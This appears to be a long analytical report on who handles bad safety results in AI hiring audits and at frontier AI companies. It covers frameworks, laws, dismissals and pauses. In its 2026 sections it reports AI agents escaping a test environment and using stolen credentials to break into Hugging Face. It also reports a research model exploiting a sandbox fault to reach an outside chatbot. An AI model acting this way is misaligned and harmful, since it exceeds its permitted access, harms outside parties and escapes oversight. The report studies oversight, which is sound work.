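The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each said it gave the score. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in the city.

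Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing and an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no tool that the law covers, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. A project owner can therefore avoid an audit without fighting it, by describing the software as one factor among many in a decision.

### Why an employer might pay for an audit and hide it

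The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

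Wright and colleagues suggest that legal advice could explain the missing reports. A bad ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, or prompt an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Fines under the city's law run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If a lawyer thought there was a 2% chance of a full year of fines, the expected cost of staying silent would be about $11,000. Wright and colleagues saw no such advice, and their data can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did.

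In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, some lawyers supported checks inside the company. Such lawyers might still oppose publishing a bad result on the company's website.

### Two complaints in two years

New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but job applicants seldom know that software has screened them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The most detailed figures come from a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, so they deserve some caution. It reports that the city received only two complaints in those two years. City staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. Of the auditors' 12 test calls to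 the city's complaint line, only three reached the right place.

The comptroller, like the senators who created the Pentagon's test office, is an outside backer with little to lose from a bad result. The city department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and start more reviews on its own initiative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned companies about the comptroller's audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had gained money and staff under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's warning was about the department's work in general, so it isn't evidence that employers have paid fines over hiring tools.

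A higher chance of a fine would make it riskier for employers not to publish an audit, but it wouldn't make publishing a bad result safer. American aviation dealt with a similar problem by waiving penalties for pilots who reported their own mistakes. Wright and colleagues found no equivalent protection from federal regulators for employers who publish an honest audit.

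## Where frontier AI companies place safety evaluation and risk reporting

Most companies that train the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, have published a safety framework that sets out which test results require which safeguards or a halt. This gives them less room to avoid scrutiny than employers in New York City, who can avoid an audit by describing their hiring software as a minor factor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these frameworks. The frameworks also show, with varying clarity, who handles a bad result between the test and the release.

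A safety test may show that a model has a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards against that ability don't work. The first result is partly good news for the company, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software is also an impressive product, but a failed safeguard has no such appeal. A company that readily announces dangerous abilities might therefore still be slow to admit that its safeguards failed.

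### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can remove sensitive details before publication.

Anthropic's own researchers run most of its safety tests. Under the May 2025 policy, the results went into reports for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decided whether a model could go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then received the decision and the reports before release. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Version 3.4 of the policy describes its governance commitments as similar to the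 earlier ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than most risk officers, because the officer approves training and release decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was also the company's chief science officer, which made him a project owner reviewing his own side of the company. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policy whether the officer belonged to the first line of defense, which runs the activity, or the second, which challenges it.

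In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, once the model could do enough AI research by itself. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one. Outsiders could read the reasoning behind the decision, which suited the company.

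Two weeks later, version 3.0 changed the consequences of a bad result. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but under the new policy a bad result can lead to a frank report without a pause. A later revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause.

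The policy gives people outside management a veto in one situation. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already create. An independent reviewer must also examine the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

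Version 3.4 sets a very high bar for "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated AI research has probably helped double the pace of progress. Management also influences whether either safeguard applies, because it writes the justification and judges how heavily it has redacted the report.

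Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly fixed this. The trust can now request an outside review itself, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewer and brief it regularly. These changes gave the trust some of the powers that make up a reporting line, namely access to information and some control over outside checks, but not control over the budget of the staff who run the tests.

Staff have a separate route for reporting that the company has broken its own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let them report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to directors. In early 2026 Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is easier than making an accusation, so staff might raise problems they would otherwise keep to themselves.

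### OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the group reads: a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report on the protections against misuse. The group then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

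OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports and, under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, halt a release. The board can reverse a decision. On paper, these powers are stronger than those of the Pentagon's test office.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weaker. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, so some may have a stake in the model under review, and leadership can make decisions without the group.

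Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not just a test score. This discretion can favour caution, and OpenAI says it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also gives a project owner room to dispute the decision.

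OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, and the company strengthened them before release. The public learned of the result before it could use the model and so fared much better than SCANA's investors, although the finding was about a dangerous ability rather than a failed safeguard.

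#### Who runs the tests

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

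Both sides agreed that separate leaders handled separate subjects. These leaders may better understand the risks in their own subjects, but they could miss a danger that falls between subjects unless Jain's office combines their findings. Who can change the testers' findings matters more than where the testers work in the company. If a tester's manager is also responsible for launching the AI system, the tester faces the problem in Prendergast's model, where a supervisor who disagrees with a worker's report also judges the worker's performance.

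#### Reviews at three stages

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process. This account comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

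The review before staff use matters because a company that tests a model only before public release may already have given the model access to company source code and internal messages.

Some safety problems appear during training, outside any formal test. On September 20, 2026, a research model used a fault in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which speeds up only the last step. Most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking the alert, so who may give the order and how sure they must be could matter more than how fast the control works.

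*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Any employee, however junior, can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Company leaders still make the final decision, and they might prefer to keep an embarrassing incident private.

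#### Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

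With a safety case, a project would stop unless its team could show that it should continue. In an ordinary review, the project continues unless somebody raises a problem, so it benefits when people say nothing. The people writing the safety case would still be tempted to make it persuasive, so somebody else would have to be free to reject it.

Outsiders may help with that. In November OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Tirole's model suggests such rules matter because reviewers who stay with a company for a long time have more opportunity to ally with the people they review.

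These arrangements may change further. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

#### What the lawyers do

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives OpenAI's legal department a large role in revising it. Several executives can propose changes, including the general counsel and the heads of safety, security and compliance, but the legal department runs the process and determines which changes are needed. OpenAI presents important changes to the board committee and publishes them within 30 days.

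The lawyers have a reason to protect the framework and may also want it to promise as little as possible, because breaking it could now mean a fine.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' frameworks give much less detail about who decides. The versions described here are the ones that Stelling and colleagues scored.

The framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave examples, such as an AGI Safety Council. In August 2025 Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The public saw a bad result but could not have learned from the framework who inside Google received it or had the power to stop the release.

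Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already give the same help, the promise might not apply. Meta's framework mentions a decision-making leadership team and a multidisciplinary review.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, set specific limits for dangerous abilities in a draft framework from February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded those limits, and the final framework in August left them out. Outsiders can't tell whether the scores caused the change, because xAI published no explanation and companies also drop thresholds they think they chose badly. The company also released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework called for, and didn't publish one until August.

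The table compares the five companies. "Unclear" means that the framework doesn't settle the question, and the company may still have an answer internally.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Its researchers, with some outside testers | Its researchers, with outside testers for the most capable models | Its researchers | Its researchers, with outside experts where relevant | Its staff |
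| Reviews the results | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed governance bodies | Leaders from several disciplines | Unclear |
| Can stop a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | Unclear | A leadership team | Unclear |
| Can overrule them | The board; also the trust if the case rests on marginal risk | The board and its safety committee | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
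| The board sees | Reports and release decisions | Any report it asks for | Unclear | Unclear | No regular reports specified |
| The public sees | Redacted Risk Reports | Test summaries and some incidents | Model cards, though the framework doesn't promise them | Some model documentation | Model cards, at least once late |

Nearly every company's safety framework promises some form of oversight. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability among the features the policies share. The companies differ mainly in whether an outsider could tell who is accountable.

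### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 0% for a practice the framework did not mention to 100% for one it described in exemplary detail. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the results.

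Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted practices that banks and power stations already use. By contrast, the best methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

The table gives the governance results for the five companies.

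| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Body that challenges management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

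A central risk function is a team that coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on this measure. NVIDIA scored highest, at 50%, because it has teams with the authority to intervene.

Companies did somewhat better at having a body that can challenge management. OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group and lost the other half partly because leadership can act without the group. Anthropic scored 25% because it asks for feedback on decisions but has no standing group to provide it. Meta scored 25% for consulting outside experts "where relevant".

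The scores rate documents, so a company that made detailed promises and broke them would do well, while a strong risk team would not save a company with a vague framework from a low score. SaferAI's researchers disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores partly reflect how new this work is, because the benchmark comes from older industries.

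The frameworks have also changed since the study, which scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and given the trust power over outside reviews. One of those changes would probably raise its score and the other lower it. OpenAI has added outside assessors and reviews at each stage. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings, and OpenAI's new rules on publication and disputes at least address that problem.

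A newer ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. Anthropic again came first, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The two rankings measure different things, but Meta's rise suggests that its 2025 scores may understate its current practice.

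### What the law requires

European rules give the most guidance on where companies should place this work. The EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to Meta.

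The code's eighth commitment divides responsibility in a way that closely resembles the three lines model. A large company meets it if it gives:

- oversight to a board committee or another independent body;
- ownership of the risks to the executives who run research or products;
- support and monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products;
- assurance to somebody such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit team or an equivalent behind them.

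The third item would rule out giving the monitoring job to a chief science officer who also runs research, but a company could give it to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer. The code also expects companies to provide enough people, money and computing power for the work, tell staff about their whistleblower policy each year, and not retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies can still choose how to structure the assurance work and whether to hire outsiders for it.

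OpenAI formally meets such a requirement by having the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes. A subsidiary's directors have their own legal duties, but they are badly placed to stop a project that the parent company wants.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on disclosure. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require a risk officer or an audit team. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which gives the state some information about models that are never released to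 the public.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company covered by these rules. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model, but the publicity might. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking their promises. New York City's hiring audits have a similar problem.

SB 53's whistleblower rules come closer to creating a reporting line. Large developers must have an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep a warning made through this channel from the board. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage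 the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

New York and Illinois will add to this in 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first state law to do so. A developer could no longer decide whether to have an outside check, but how much the audit helped would depend heavily on who chose the auditor and what the auditor was allowed to see.

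### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, which also made it subject to the rules for listed American companies. A listed company must have an audit committee of only independent directors, though a newly listed one has a year to complete it. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor and must provide a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. From the second annual report, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and for a company of Anthropic's size the outside auditor must check them too.

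Only the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and it gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Large listed companies usually have internal auditors anyway, partly because checking financial controls takes so much work. These rules concern a company's accounts and don't require anyone to audit a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons.

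Experience at other listed companies suggests that going public won't automatically lead to such audits. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, five of which were American companies listed on Nasdaq or part of one. Microsoft scored 50% for using internal audit in its AI framework, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA scored 0%. Anthropic scored 25% before its listing, higher than four of the five.

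A stock market listing may have more effect through the rules on what companies tell investors. A dangerous result that could delay an important model might also move the share price, so lawyers would have a reason to limit who sees it, as they did with Google's prediction markets. But once the company makes public statements about its safety, the same lawyers have to worry about whether those statements are misleading, so they would want to know about a bad result early, even if they wanted few others to know.

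Employees also gain some protection, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if only to their own supervisors. That could protect an Anthropic engineer, even one whose job has nothing to do with safety, who says the company misled investors about a failed safeguard, but it might not protect one who says only that the model is dangerous.

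## What happened when AI company staff reported bad news

Whether employees use reporting channels depends partly on what happened to the last person who spoke up. There were several examples at AI companies in 2026, many connected to one incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help with a task.

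OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its internal records of the attack. Their report, released in late August, helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), though the researchers called their investigation "brief". By early October, OpenAI had dismissed two of the employees who worked on the investigation.

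### A letter from more than 1,100 employees

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

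The voice bystander effect makes people in a group less likely to speak up, but signing a joint letter was safer than speaking alone because a company can't easily punish 394 people. The signatories also accused nobody. They wanted something that would apply to the whole industry, so none of them had to tell a manager that a particular model should stop.

For the same reason, the letter is only weak evidence of how staff would treat a bad result on their own project. An engineer could want the industry to slow down and still resent a test that delays the model she has spent a year on. The signatories could also only propose the idea, since they had no budget for it and no power to keep it going if governments or executives lost interest.

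### Two resignations and a call for more

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He built models and did not oversee their safety. On September 8 he announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". The announcement had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

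*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely agree in public with someone who has just quit in protest. But Hubinger was not one of the two people who approve training and releases under Anthropic's policy. Coxon's warning was also a judgement about where the whole industry is heading, which no single test could confirm or refute. The case reveals little about how Anthropic treats an employee who reports that a particular safeguard has failed.

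David Robinson worked much more directly on the tools. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches.

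Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the stakes of the inevitable failures were growing with the technology's capabilities. He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem was cultural. He said much the same to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's rules, so his criticism is a good reason not to judge a company by its safety framework alone.

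In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin adds that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

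The cancelled launch is a better answer to Robinson's complaint than the statement was, because it shows OpenAI would stop a product over a bad result. But it could also support his complaint if the model failed because the company was preparing launches faster than it could make them safe.

Some readers were more suspicious of Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. Wealth makes it easier to quit, so it may help explain who speaks and when. But it has little bearing on whether they are right, and critics who still hold shares could lose money if people believe them.

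In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more employees to quit. Mass departures could make it harder for a company to recruit or to reassure the public that careful people are in charge. They would also remove the employees most likely to notice and report a failing safeguard. If the least worried people stay, fewer staff will object during later safety reviews, and executives may wrongly take that as good news.

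### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on getting AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which appeared in the July letter.

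OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaching confidence. It told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

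The three published their own account on October 8, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied acting outside their job mandates or leaking information about Astra to the news site The Information. They thought the dismissals were frightening colleagues into silence.

The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said she was fired for accessing an executive's email.

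Some of what the three wrote partly supports OpenAI's account. Wang acknowledged opening a sensitive email meant for the executive. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. People acting in good faith can still break a rule when the rules are unsettled. A company that can't control what its staff tell outside reviewers also has a legitimate reason to invite fewer reviewers.

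But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets. But according to 爱范儿, he thought the type of information was crucial to whether the company's response was justified. A dated list of violations would be much easier to assess than a "pattern of misconduct".

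The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But in November, OpenAI placed assessors from METR and other organizations inside the company. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was trying to get rid of outside scrutiny, although the publicity may also have made METR harder to drop.

Both readings could be partly true, because a dismissal can deter people whatever its motive. Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence know that METR's main technical contact lost his job, and that he says it was over how he talked to METR. The next person in that role will probably be more guarded, and may hold back things that OpenAI would have been happy to share. The three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal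 memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The case also suggests that reporting to other safety staff may not always protect safety staff from retaliation. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him.

### Lawyers and the Meta research

These accounts show little of what company lawyers did. The best-known recent allegations about lawyers come from Meta's virtual reality business, which was not an AI project. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about research on children who used the company's headsets. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress allegations and supporting documents.

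The group alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on young people's safety. They said the scrutiny increased after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss then ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

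Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That is a reasonable explanation for deleting a recording, but a weaker one for keeping no anonymous note of what the researchers had learned.

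The 180 studies show that Meta did not stop the research, but not which questions the lawyers removed. If lawyers change a study before it begins, they don't need to suppress the result, and the company can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem. Lawyers could do the same to a safety evaluation by narrowing the test plan, and an outside reviewer who saw only the final report couldn't tell.

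### Pauses, delays and a cancelled launch

AI companies also stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. The table lists the main cases. Axios reported the first in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), and OpenAI described the second in November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the last on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Decision | What prompted it | Length |
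|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August | It had early evidence that Astra might reach its highest danger level for hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed safety tests | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November |
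| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | A wish to improve security and alignment; Amodei said no incident prompted it | At least six weeks, to January |

The cancelled launch is the clearest case of a failure-revealing tool working as intended. Tests of a nearly finished product gave a bad result, and the people who could have released it anyway did not. In the September pause, a monitoring system detected a problem and the company stopped far more than the one job involved. Neither warning depended on an employee being brave enough to confront a manager, which may be part of why they succeeded, but OpenAI's leaders still had to decide how to respond.

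It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about six weeks after the cancelled launch, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall on November 17, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the delay didn't do lasting damage to OpenAI's technical position. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in late October, while OpenAI had no new flagship to answer it, and rivals had a few weeks to win customers with less competition. Whether OpenAI lost sales for good depends on how many customers switched during those weeks and stayed away, which rankings can't measure.

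Anthropic's delay seems to have cost the company little so far. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the company went public, and by December 4 its shares were about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors were clearly not alarmed. The safety benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause probably costs it more, because it gives up sales of models it has already paid to train.

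Anthropic's written policy no longer requires it to pause, so its voluntary delay in November went beyond what it had promised. But a voluntary delay is less dependable than a binding one because the executives who chose it can also end it.

### Chief executives who asked for limits

In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On September 12, four days after Coxon's post and six weeks after the employees' letter, Altman also promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The post and the letter may have influenced the executives, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which had prompted much of the alarm.

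Amodei's proposals in November went further. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is already trying a version of this voluntarily, but waits only 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals must do the same.

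A law like Amodei's would subject his own company's models, as well as other companies', to outside checks, and it would stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic while it waited. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But self-interest doesn't make the proposed checks useless, and a government with the power to block training could also block Anthropic's.

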